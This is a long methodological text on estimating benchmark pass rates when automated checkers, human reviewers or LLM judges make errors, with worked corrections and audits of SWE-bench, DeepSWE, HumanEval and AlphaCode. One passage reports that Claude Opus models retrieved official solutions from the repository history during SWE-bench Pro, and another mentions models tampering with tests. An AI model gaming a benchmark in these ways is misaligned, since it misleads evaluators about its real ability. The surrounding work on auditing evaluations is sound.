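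Medical researchers call the underlying problem partial verification bias, which arises when the result of a new test influences who gets the definitive one. In prostate screening, a typical case described in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, men have a biopsy only if their blood test is above a threshold, so doctors know little about cancer among the men below it. The error was common for decades. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 investigations from 1976–1980, 26% of which had verification bias that their authors had not recognised, and another review in which 54% of 112 studies had the bias.

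Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, work through a heart scan that 2,688 patients received. Only 471 of them also had the definitive test, an angiogram:

| | Diseased | Healthy | Not verified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan positive | 195 | 232 | 996 | 1,423 |
| Scan negative | 5 | 39 | 1,221 | 1,265 |

Doctors verified 30% of the patients with positive scans and 3.5% of those with negative scans. Among verified patients, the scan's sensitivity is 195/200, or 97.5%, and its specificity is 39/271, or 14.4%. Begg and Greenes's standard correction takes the shares of verified patients in each row with and without the disease and applies them to everyone in that row. This gives about 650 diseased patients among the positives and 144 among the negatives, so the sensitivity falls to 81.9% and the specificity rises to 59.2%.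 The predictive values do not change, because they are calculated within a row.

The 95% interval for the corrected sensitivity is wide, from 68% to 93%, because the estimate depends on five diseased patients among the 44 verified negatives, and each of the five represents about 29 people. The method assumes that the decision to verify depended only on the scan result, or on other recorded facts that the analysis includes. For a benchmark, auditing random samples of the passes and of the failures meets this condition, but auditing whichever passes look suspicious does not.

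The same distortion appears in work on AI benchmarks. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes scanners, which are language models that read transcripts and flag possible faults in the benchmark. People then reviewed a sample chosen to contain a high proportion of flagged transcripts. The reviewers confirmed an unclear answer format in 20 transcripts, and a scanner based on GPT-5.4 had flagged 14 of them, an apparent sensitivity of 70%. When the researchers weighted each reviewed transcript by the number of transcripts it represented, the sensitivity fell to 25% (interval 13% to 51%). The precision was 37% with or without the weights.

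In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an automated verifier checked 998 questions from cybersecurity benchmarks and found that the stored answer was wrong in 238, or 23.8%. All 998 had been flagged because models disagreed with the stored answer, so the paper does not apply the 23.8% to the benchmarks as a whole.

Another design estimates the false acceptance rate directly by giving the checker examples already known to be right or wrong. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) took one example that should pass and one that should fail from each sampled task, 200 in all, and had two annotators check the labels blind. The checker made two false acceptances and two false rejections, a rate of 2% for each. Two false acceptances in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.6% to 7.0%. The examples were also built for the purpose,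 so a model's own mistakes may be easier or harder to catch.

### Sample sizes

If a share *q* of the passes is wrong, estimating it to within *d* at 95% confidence takes about

$$m = \frac{1.96^2\,q(1-q)}{d^2}$$

random reviews. Since *q* is what the evaluator wants to find out, the calculation needs a guess or a small pilot.

| Share of passes that are wrong | Reviews for ± 5 points | ± 3 points | ± 2 points |
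|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73 | 203 | 456 |
| 10% | 138 | 384 | 864 |
| 20% | 246 | 683 | 1,537 |
| 30% | 323 | 896 | 2,017 |

An evaluator who can't estimate *q* in advance can plan for the worst case of 50%, where auditing 384 accepted outputs gives a margin of ±5 points. This margin applies to *q*, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The margin on the corrected pass rate is smaller because the formula multiplies *q* by the pass rate *p*. At a pass rate of 80%, a margin of ±5 points becomes ±4.

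On a finite benchmark with *N*₁ passes, the required number of reviews falls from *m* to *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)/*N*₁). With 400 passes, for example, 138 reviews become 103 and 384 become 196. If a benchmark has only a few dozen passes, it is sensible to review them all.

The sample sizes in the table are also only correct if reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share *S* of the errors and never raise a false alarm, the estimate has to be multiplied by 1/*S*, which also widens its margin. For a 10% rate and a margin of 5 points, Mohl and colleagues calculated a sample size of 147 transcripts if reviewers catch 95% of errors, 177 if they catch 80%, and 292 if they catch half.

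When reviewers find no errors, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, so the evaluator needs a different calculation. If a share *q* of the passes is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *m* randomly chosen passes is (1 − *q*)^*m*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives a 95% upper limit of roughly 3/*m*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If reviewers find no errors in 60 passes, the share of wrong passes could still be as high as about 5%. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of passes are wrong, an evaluator needs to review about 300 passes and find no errors.

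An audit also needs more clean reviews if the reviewer misses some faults. To rule out a 5% fault rate, Mohl and colleagues ask for at least 59 clean reviews from a perfect reviewer, about 75 from one who catches 80% of faults, and about 120 from one who catches half. Their figure of 99 clean reviews to rule out a 2.5% rate is too low, because the same formula gives 119, and 99 reviews rule out only 3%.

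The rule matters most for failures on hard benchmarks. If a model passes 100 of 500 tasks and all 50 audited failures are wrong, more than 5% of the 400 failures could still be right, which would add over 4 points to the 20% pass rate. A large share of the reviews on such a benchmark should therefore go to failures.

### Stratified sampling

Splitting the outputs by checker verdict is already a form of stratified sampling, in which the evaluator samples each group separately and weights the results by group size. Splitting the passes further helps if an easily obtained signal predicts which ones are wrong. Suppose a second model marks 100 of the 400 passes as doubtful, and 45% of those are wrong, compared with 5% of the other 300. The overall error share is 15%, as before. Reviewing 100 passes chosen at random would estimate that share to within 6.1 points. Reviewing 43 of the doubtful passes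 and 57 of the others would reduce the margin to 4.7 points. A simple random sample would need about 141 reviews to match that.

The doubtful passes are now over-represented, so the evaluator must weight each group by its true size. Counting errors among the 100 reviews without weighting would give an expected error share of about 22% instead of 15%. An inaccurate signal wastes some reviews but does not bias the weighted estimate, provided that selection within each group is random and every group gets some reviews.

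Evaluators can test such a design on data with known answers before paying for labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) does this with 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. It groups outputs by the confidence of the model that produced them, then simulates 5,000 audits at each of five sizes, using only the sampled labels for each estimate.

### Repeated attempts on one task

All these sample sizes assume that each review brings independent information. Two passes on the same task usually don't, because both may slip through the same gap in the tests. If an audit covers *k* passes from each task, and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same task, the variance of the error share is larger than for independent reviews by a factor of

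$$1 + (k-1)\rho$$

An audit of 100 passes, five from each of 20 tasks, might find 15 wrong. On a large benchmark, the margin would be ± 7.0 points if the reviews were independent. If results within a task have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the variance triples, so the 100 reviews are equivalent to about 33 independent ones and the margin is ± 12.1 points. With ρ = 1, they are equivalent to only 20, one for each task.

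Evaluators don't have to guess ρ. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which take the correlation from the data. If *e* is 1 for a wrong pass and 0 for a right one, ē is the average of *e*, and *m* is the number of audited passes, then

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{m}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{tasks}}\Big(\sum_{\text{passes on the task}}(e-\bar e)\Big)^2}$$

Errors that bunch together on a few tasks produce large inner sums, and squaring makes them larger. On real scores, Miller found that adjusting for clustering multiplied the standard error by 1.9 on MGSM, which repeats each mathematics question in several languages, and by 3 on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text. As these figures show, assuming independence makes intervals too narrow when tasks are positively correlated. Mohl and colleagues say the opposite, that the assumption may make intervals too wide when a benchmark's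 tasks are highly correlated.

An audit works best when it covers as many tasks as possible, ideally with one pass from each. The evaluator then has to weight each reviewed pass by the number of passes on its task. Otherwise a task that the model passed once in ten attempts counts as much as one that it passed ten times.

More attempts per task are also an inefficient way to make the pass rate itself more precise. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, making four attempts at each question instead of one halves the variance of the score. Doubling the number of questions, with one attempt at each, would also halve it with half as many total attempts.

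### The AlphaCode check

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* is an early example of developers publishing such an audit alongside a benchmark. The 50 problems that the researchers checked by hand for each dataset were a random selection from those that a model with one billion parameters had solved. The table of results gives no intervals, but the sample size is enough to work them out. The Wilson interval suits small samples and low error rates better than the usual formula. For an observed share *q* in a sample of *m*, with *z* = 1.96, it is

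$$\frac{q + \dfrac{z^2}{2m} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{m} + \dfrac{z^2}{4m^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{m}}$$

| Dataset | Wrong among 50 accepted programs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| APPS | 30 (60%) | 46% to 72% |
| HumanEval | 15 (30%) | 19% to 44% |
| CodeContests before extra tests and filtering | 31 (62%) | 48% to 74% |
| CodeContests as released | 2 (4%) | 1% to 13% |

Fifty programs were enough to show that adding tests and removing poorly tested problems worked, since the intervals before and after are far apart, but too few to estimate the finished dataset's error rate precisely. Two errors in 50 are consistent with a rate anywhere from one wrong program in 90 accepted to one in eight. Narrowing that interval to 4% ± 2 points would have taken about 370 programs. The audit's interval is probably a little too wide, because the CodeContests validation set has only 117 problems, so the audit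 covered at least 43% of those that the model had solved.

The model also made far more attempts per problem on CodeContests (up to a million) than on APPS (10,000) or HumanEval (200), and more attempts give a wrong program more chances to be accepted. The researchers point out that this works against CodeContests, so the comparison probably understates its advantage.

The researchers reviewed one program per problem, so the 4% is an average over solved problems rather than over all accepted programs. They reviewed no rejected programs, so the 4% is not enough to fully correct AlphaCode's pass rate.

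### What an audit report must disclose

To recompute the corrected pass rate and its interval, a reader needs:

- the number of tasks, the attempts at each, and the total passes and failures;
- for every group that the evaluator sampled separately, its size, the number of outputs reviewed, and how many of them the reviewers judged right, wrong or impossible to decide;
- the rule that selected the outputs, including whether it was random;
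- the verdict on each reviewed output with the name of its task, if any task contributed more than one.

Undecided cases need their own count because they can shift the result. When two people checked 50 of the automated verdicts in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, they confirmed 46, found two wrong and could not resolve two. The paper reports 92% agreement, with an interval from 81.2% to 96.8%. Because it gives all three counts, a reader can instead leave out the unresolved cases and calculate 46 of 48, or 95.8%.

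The AlphaCode paper gives the sample size, the model, the number of attempts and the selection rule. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) also released the individual markings for HumanEval and APPS in *AlphaCode data materials*, but the file list has none for CodeContests.

Error rates also need a stated denominator. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) describes an audit of 600 responses. The researchers fixed the verifier and the sampling plan before seeing any human labels, hid the model's identity and the automatic verdicts from the annotators, and recorded the sampling weights. They define the "false-acceptance rate" as the probability that an accepted response is wrong, which is the false discovery rate. Because the paper gives the formula, readers can tell that this rate should not be used in the Rogan–Gladen correction.

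## Who decides that an accepted output was wrong

The corrections described so far treat the reference judgement as the truth. That judgement comes from a reviewer, who may be a software maintainer, a paid annotator or another language model, and all of them make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* points out that a checker's estimated error rates therefore describe its agreement with the reviewer. The corrected pass rate then estimates the share of attempts that the reviewer would approve.

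Suppose a reviewer in the thousand-attempt example approves 90% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones, and that these mistakes are unrelated to the checker's. The reviewer approves 270 of the weaker model's 300 correct outputs and 35 of its 700 wrong ones, for a total of 305. Measured against those verdicts, the checker's false acceptance rate is 13.7% instead of 10%, and its false rejection rate is 14.8% instead of 5%. With these rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 30.5%, which is the reviewer's approval rate. This is close to the true 30% only because the reviewer's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. They don't cancel for the stronger model, where the reviewer approves 730 outputs, so the correction gives 73% when the true rate is 80%.

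An evaluator who knows the reviewer's error rates can apply the formula a second time, with the reviewer in the checker's place: (0.73 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.80. Estimating the checker's own error rates also requires assuming that the reviewer and the checker err independently. This is doubtful for code, since a rare edge case that no test covers is also easy for a reviewer to overlook. When both miss the same bugs, the checker seems more accurate than it is.

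### METR's maintainer review

METR corrected for reviewer error in its maintainer review of March 2026. Four active maintainers decided whether they would merge each AI-written patch into their project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, which together account for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models that had attempted the benchmark, all released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and three versions of Claude Sonnet.

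The maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by models, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The main analysis uses only the passing patches and counts every failing patch as one that a maintainer would reject. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, and METR did not tell them who had written each one. They couldn't run the project's usual automated checks because the code was an old version, but they knew that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

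To measure how noisy these decisions were, METR added 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would then score 100%.

The models' acceptance rate averaged 34.9 percentage points below their pass rate before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. Together the two gaps imply an average pass rate of about 57.7% and an acceptance rate of 22.8%, which the division raises to 33.5%. About 60% of the passing patches were therefore unacceptable according to the maintainers' unadjusted verdicts, and about 42% after the adjustment.

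The effect on METR's time horizons was larger. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. The evidence that models also improve more slowly by the maintainers' standard is much weaker. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1.

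### What dividing by 68% assumes

METR's adjustment is the Rogan–Gladen formula applied to the reviewer. If *m* is the share of attempts that the maintainers accept, and they accept no wrong patches and reject 32% of correct ones, then

$$\hat\theta = \frac{m - 0}{1 - 0 - 0.32} = \frac{m}{0.68}$$

The adjustment uses a sensitivity of 0.68, which METR measured on human patches. It also assumes a specificity of 1, which METR could not measure because it had no comparable set of patches known to be bad. Maintainers who read code without running it will probably miss some bugs, which would make the true specificity lower than 1.

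The sensitivity is also uncertain, because it comes from human patches but METR applies it to model-written ones. METR acknowledges that the maintainers may have recognised human patches that were already in their project, or guessed from the style that a model had written the others. If that made them more lenient towards the human patches, their sensitivity for correct model-written patches is below 68%. It could also be higher, because standards change and some of the rejected human patches may deserve rejection today.

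| Assumption about the maintainers | Corrected rate | Gap to the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR's (sensitivity 68%, specificity 100%) | 33.5% | 24.2 points |
| They accept 10% of the wrong patches that pass the tests | 29.4% | 28.3 points |
| They were right to reject 5 of the 15 human patches (sensitivity 76%) | 30.0% | 27.8 points |
| They accept only 60% of correct patches by models | 38.0% | 19.7 points |

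The gap remains after all of these changes. However, METR's standard error of 2.7 points is too small because it leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline. With 32 of 47 human patches accepted, the 95% interval for the sensitivity runs from 54% to 80%. Including the baseline uncertainty raises the standard error to about 4.3 points and widens the interval for the gap from ± 5.3 to ± 8.4 points.

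METR's treatment of failing patches relies on a small sample. The 31 failing patches covered 27 tasks, and METR found only one task (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch. If 3.7% of all failures were valid, the acceptance rate before normalising would rise by 1.6 points. But one in 27 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 18%, and a rate of 18% would add nearly 8 points. The patches also came from a pilot and a later check, not a random draw. And since "valid" meant that a maintainer had approved the patch, the one case could equally be a bad patch that the tests caught and the maintainer accepted.

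It is hard to tell how far the result depends on these four maintainers. After normalising, the gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single maintainer, and the two scikit-learn maintainers divided the patches between them, so there is no measure of how often two maintainers would agree about the same patch. With 47 human patches across three projects, it is also difficult to tell whether a large gap reflects a strict maintainer or poor model performance on that project.

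### Wrong code and badly written code

Testing whether the checker accepts wrong code means counting only the maintainers' rejections for functional failures, where a patch did not do its job or broke other code, and leaving out those for poor quality. METR charts this breakdown for each model but does not print the numbers. According to its description, maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of Opus 4's failures were only of quality, whereas the older model had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, and GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

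The unadjusted gap of 34.9 points is the share of all attempts that passed the tests but that a maintainer rejected for any reason, so it is an upper limit on the functional failures that the maintainers found. If half of those rejections were for quality alone, functional failures would make up 17.5% of attempts, and the corrected pass rate would be about 40%.

That calculation cannot reuse the 68% baseline, which also mixes rejections for style with rejections for faulty code. If the maintainers rejected 12 of the 15 rejected human patches only for style, they judged 44 of all 47 human patches to be functionally sound. Their sensitivity to working code would then be 94%, and dividing by 0.68 would overcorrect. Correcting for wrong code requires knowing why the maintainers rejected the human patches as well as the models' patches.

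The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable. When METR applied a more lenient standard, counting every passing patch rated above 80% as a success, the unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points, which suggests that roughly a third of the rejected patches were close to acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. METR cautions that its models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise a patch after review, so the rejections don't show that the models couldn't produce an acceptable patch.

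### Datacurve's audit of SWE-bench Pro

Datacurve, a startup, used a language model as its reference for whether a patch was correct. In May 2026 it released DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks, with an audit comparing DeepSWE's checkers with those of SWE-bench Pro, an established benchmark maintained by Scale AI. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on each task, for about 900 attempts per benchmark. The language model then judged whether each patch solved its task.

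| | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 8.5% | 24.0% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% |

In one of the false negatives, the original developer had rewritten a private helper function, and the tests imported that function by name. A model put the same logic directly into the calling code, and its patch worked but failed the tests.

VentureBeat writes that SWE-bench Pro's checkers "accepted wrong implementations 8.5% of the time", which reads like a false acceptance rate, meaning a share of the wrong attempts. Datacurve's own page says only that the checkers "produced 8% false positives and 25% false negatives" and names no denominator. Both figures are almost certainly shares of all reviewed attempts, because VentureBeat also reports that the audit found incorrect verdicts on roughly a third of the attempts, and 8.5% plus the 24.0% for false negatives is 32.5%. If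 the figures were shares of the wrong attempts and of the correct attempts, the overall error rate would be a weighted average of them and could not exceed 24%. This reasoning fails if VentureBeat got its "third" by adding two rates with different denominators.

The denominator changes the correction considerably. If *p* is the pass rate of the audited attempts, the possible readings give:

| What the 8.5% and 24.0% are shares of | Corrected pass rate | If *p* = 30% | If *p* = 50% |
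|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | *p* − 0.085 + 0.240 | 45.5% | 65.5% |
| Wrong attempts and correct attempts | (*p* − 0.085) / 0.675 | 31.9% | 61.5% |
| Passes and failures | 0.915*p* + 0.240(1 − *p*) | 44.3% | 57.8% |

On the most likely reading, SWE-bench Pro's scores were on average 15.5 points too low, because its checkers wrongly rejected far more patches than they wrongly accepted. The checkers are also worse than the published percentages suggest. At a pass rate of 30%, they would have accepted 16% of the wrong patches and rejected 53% of the correct ones. The 15.5 points are an average over ten configurations, so they can't simply be added to any one model's score.

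An audit also has to decide whether to count a pass as wrong when the model obtained correct code by a disallowed route. The SWE-bench Pro environment included the project's full version history, with the official solution in it. Datacurve's judge found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had retrieved that solution in more than 12% of their reviewed attempts, which accounted for about 25% and 18% of their passes, respectively. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did so. A copied official solution is presumably correct code, so the share of false positives depends on whether the audit counts these passes as wrong.

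The 900 attempts also cover only 30 tasks, so they give less information than 900 independent attempts would. If verdict errors on the same task have a correlation of 0.3, the attempts give about as much information as 93 independent ones, and the margin of error on the 24.0% is about ±9 points.

Datacurve made DeepSWE, designed the audit and chose the judge, and it benefits commercially if DeepSWE looks more reliable than SWE-bench Pro. It published the tasks, transcripts and evaluation software so that others can check the work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit by a company with no stake in DeepSWE, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, which supports the comparison's unfavorable result for SWE-bench Pro.

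The other half has had less scrutiny. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran each of DeepSWE's 113 reference solutions through the checker for its task. At first all 113 failed because a component was missing from Kim's setup. After Kim fixed this, four still failed, and they failed again when run alone. The cause could be a faulty task, an unreliable test or a software package that had changed since Datacurve built the environment. This check tests only for false rejections. The four failures are also consistent with Datacurve's low figure, since a random sample of 30 tasks would miss all four 29% of the time.

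Datacurve revised the benchmark two weeks later. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) describes fixes for changed software packages, the removal of unreliable tests, and grading in a separate environment where a model can't tamper with the tests. Most scores moved by only a few points, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%. Datacurve had also changed the environment the models work in, so these differences don't measure checker error. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also lists DeepSWE results, but takes them from Datacurve's leaderboard. Neither the revision nor Epoch AI's listing is an independent test of whether DeepSWE's checkers accept wrong patches.

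### When the reference is a language model

Datacurve's figures depend on the accuracy of its judge, and language models can be poor at spotting mistakes. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Beyond Consensus*. They had 14 models write comments explaining the mistakes in 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models, and the five sets that were new for this study took about 200 hours of labour.

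Most of the judges recognised more than 96% of the valid comments but typically less than 25% of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. It is easy to overlook because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge that approved everything would be right more than 92% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but recognised the fewest valid ones, 83.8%.

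Such a judge would ruin an audit. Take the earlier example of 500 tasks, where 60 of the 400 passes are wrong and 4 of the 100 failures are right, and suppose that the judge recognises 96% of correct outputs and 25% of wrong ones:

| | Truth | According to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs among the 400 passes | 60 | 29 |
| Correct outputs among the 100 failures | 4 | 76 |
| Corrected pass rate | 68.8% | 89.4% |

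The raw pass rate was 80%, so the audit moves the score in the wrong direction. The judge misses 45 of the 60 wrong passes, and nearly half of the passes it flags are correct. It distorts the score most among the failures, where it marks 72 wrong outputs as correct and wrongly rejected by the checker. An audit limited to passes would avoid that error but would still estimate that 7% of passes are wrong, when 15% are.

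Datacurve's results for SWE-bench Pro, with many apparent false rejections and few false acceptances, are what an agreeable judge would produce, but its results for DeepSWE are not. Most of the models that VentureBeat lists fail the majority of DeepSWE's tasks, so an agreeable judge would have overturned many failures. Datacurve's judge overturned the verdicts on about 1% of all attempts, so it was probably much stricter than the judges that Jain and colleagues tested, at least on those tasks. Experts could settle the question by checking a random sample of the overturned verdicts.

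The 14 models date from 2023 to 2025 and judged a single kind of task, so newer judges may do better. To show that one does, an evaluator has to measure separately how many wrong outputs it catches, because overall agreement with humans isn't enough.

Polling several judges still misses most invalid comments. In the same experiment, a majority vote of all 14 judges caught only 19.2% of them. Jain and colleagues did better with a "minority veto", which counts a comment as invalid if at least four judges object. It caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and recognised 95.5% of the valid ones. Its largest error in estimating a model's share of valid comments was 2.8 points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge. But choosing four as the threshold required human labels, and no voting rule can catch the 26% of invalid comments that every judge missed.

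### Estimating error rates without trusted labels

Medical researchers often have several imperfect tests and no reference standard. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* describes their usual approach. A latent class model treats each patient's true condition as unobserved and estimates the prevalence and error rates that best explain the pattern of results. On a benchmark, the same method would use the verdicts of several checkers on the same outputs.

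With three checkers there are eight possible patterns of accept and reject. If the checkers' errors are independent once one knows whether an output is correct, the probability of all three accepting is

$$P(\text{all accept}) = \theta\,(1-r_1)(1-r_2)(1-r_3) + (1-\theta)\,a_1 a_2 a_3$$

and the other seven patterns have similar formulas. The eight frequencies sum to 1, so they provide seven independent facts, and there are seven unknowns: the true rate θ and two error rates for each checker. Two checkers would provide three facts for five unknowns, which is too few.

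The method works because, under this independence assumption, two checkers' verdicts can only be correlated through the truth. Their covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(v_1, v_2) = \theta(1-\theta)\,J_1 J_2$$

where *v* is 1 for an acceptance and *J* is Youden's index. Accurate checkers agree often and inaccurate ones seldom, so comparing the three pairs shows how good each checker is relative to the others. The evaluator must also assume that the checkers are better than chance. Otherwise the data fit equally well if "correct" and "wrong" swap places.

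If two checkers share a blind spot, they agree on wrong outputs, and a model that infers accuracy from agreement will overestimate theirs. Medical tests can share blind spots when they measure the same substance or all miss mild cases. The problem is likely to be worse for language models because, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes, they share training data, model families and post-training methods. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the effect on a panel of nine models. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the panel provides as much information as about 2.2 independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

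Asking one model the same question repeatedly is even less informative. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2026) had seven open-weight models judge whether 250 answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged each answer ten times with each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgements. The answers also had human labels, which the latent class model did not use. On the 150 answers from the easier half of the benchmark, ten repeated judgements gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

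On these data, the standard latent class model's 95% interval for the false acceptance rate did not contain the value from the human labels in any of the 42 combinations of model, prompt and half of the benchmark. It also underestimated the sum of the two error rates in all 42, typically by 31 points. The latent class model assumes that errors are independent, so it can fit a judge that makes the same mistake ten times out of ten only by estimating very low error rates.

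Zhang and Martinez added a parameter for the correlation between repeated judgements. Adding it raised the coverage on the easier half to 90%, but it requires at least five judgements per item. Accuracy still depended on the judge, with an average error in the estimated share of correct answers of 2.7 points when *J* was above 0.8 and 33.5 points when it was below 0.2. For judges worse than chance, the model ranked wrong answers above correct ones. The parameter describes one judge's repeated judgements, so it does not correct for mistakes that different judges share.

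Medical statisticians have studied models that allow for such shared errors. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found in simulations that ignoring dependence between tests biases the estimates, while allowing for it among diseased patients reduces precision only slightly, even when the tests are independent. Treating one imperfect test as a perfect reference was still much worse than wrongly assuming independence. This is a reason not to treat a single judge's verdicts as correct, but an unlabelled panel is still unreliable when all its members miss the same mistakes.

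A few trusted human labels greatly reduce the error in these estimates. Where *J* was about 0.16, Zhang and Martinez revealed the human labels for only five to seven items, and the average error in the estimated share of correct answers fell from 28.6 to 3.0 points. They chose those items to match the true proportion of correct answers, which an evaluator could not do in practice, so a random sample would help less. Jain and colleagues found a similar effect when they used the judges' verdicts to estimate the accuracy of all the models and judges together. Without human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, worse than a majority vote on cleaned data. With labels for five models' comments, it fell to 1.2 points for the sixth.

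Zhang and Martinez recommend measuring *J* on a small labelled sample before relying on a latent class model. If the labels are a random sample and the evaluator only needs an overall rate, they prefer prediction-powered inference, which doesn't depend on how the judge's errors are related.

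## Regrading past results with stronger tests

An evaluator who distrusts a checker can improve it instead of correcting the pass rate for its errors. For code, this means writing more tests, running them on the outputs that the old tests accepted, and publishing the new score beside the old one. The evaluator doesn't have to run the models again if their outputs were stored. Readers can also easily rerun and inspect a failed test, whereas they may have to trust a reviewer's verdict.

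New tests can only take passes away. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, point out that any program that passes the enlarged set of tests has also passed the old set. If *a* and *r* are the old false acceptance and false rejection rates, and *a*′ and *r*′ the new ones, the pass rate falls by

$$p - p' = (1-\theta)(a-a') + \theta(r'-r)$$

The fall in the pass rate after regrading includes both wrong outputs that the new tests catch and correct outputs that they reject. It leaves out wrong outputs that pass both sets of tests, so it does not measure all of the old checker's false acceptances.

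In the thousand-attempt example, the weaker model has 355 passes, of which 285 are correct. Suppose new tests catch 40 of the 70 wrong passes but also reject 15 correct ones. The pass rate falls from 35.5% to 30%, which matches the true rate only because the 30 wrong outputs the checker still accepts cancel out the 30 correct ones it now rejects. The stronger model's pass rate of 78% is already below its true rate of 80%, so any further rejections make its score less accurate.

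### EvalPlus and HumanEval

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced an early example, EvalPlus. It adds tests to HumanEval, which did poorly in the AlphaCode audit and has 164 short programming tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. EvalPlus uses a language model to write test inputs, then automatically alters them to make many more. It takes the expected outputs from a reference solution and discards any input that breaks the task's rules.

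The developers' *EvalPlus Poster* reports that their benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764.1 tests per task. They also fixed incorrect reference solutions. They evaluated 26 models, and almost all scores fell, by up to 23.1% when each model gave only its most likely answer. A reduced version with 16.1 tests per task was about as effective as the full one, so the number of tests is a poor guide to their strength.

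### Patches that behave differently from the original fix

Most work on stronger tests uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people selected from the 2,294 in SWE-bench. Each task is to resolve an issue, usually a bug report or a request for a change, from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model does not see the tests, and the checker runs only the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the issue.

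Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined all 877 patches that this checker had accepted from three tools: CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands. They first ran every test file in each project instead of only the changed ones. After they excluded unreliable tests and tests of code formatting, 68 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the original fix passed. Counting those patches as failures lowers the tools' scores by 4.5 points on average. The projects' developers had already written these tests, so a benchmark would need only extra computing time to use them.

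The researchers then built PatchDiff, which gives a language model the accepted patch and the original fix and prompts it to write a test that one passes and the other fails. To exclude unreliable tests, PatchDiff runs each one 20 times on both versions and keeps it only if one version passes every time and the other fails at least once. PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). The researchers call these 260 patches suspicious, and 215 of them had passed all the projects' own tests.

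One suspicious patch was for SymPy, a mathematics library. In a certain mode, SymPy wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point. CodeStory's patch stopped this by switching off the check in that mode. PatchDiff's test created a point with an imaginary coordinate, which the original fix rejected and CodeStory's patch accepted.

A patch can behave differently from the original fix and still be correct, so one researcher examined a sample of 77 suspicious patches and consulted a second about unclear cases. They judged 22 (28.6%) certainly incorrect, 4 (5.2%) correct and 51 (66.2%) uncertain. In the uncertain cases, the issue did not make clear which behavior was right. For example, one issue reported an error when saving a figure from the plotting library Matplotlib. Both the patch and the original fix removed the error, but only the original fix kept the figure's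 drawing surface available after reloading, a behavior the issue did not mention.

If 28.6% of all 260 suspicious patches are wrong, about 74 are wrong. Another 23 patches were not suspicious but failed the projects' own tests, which brings the total to about 97 wrong patches, or 11% of those accepted. From this, Wang and colleagues estimate that the tools' scores were 6.4 points too high on average (the abstract gives 6.2).

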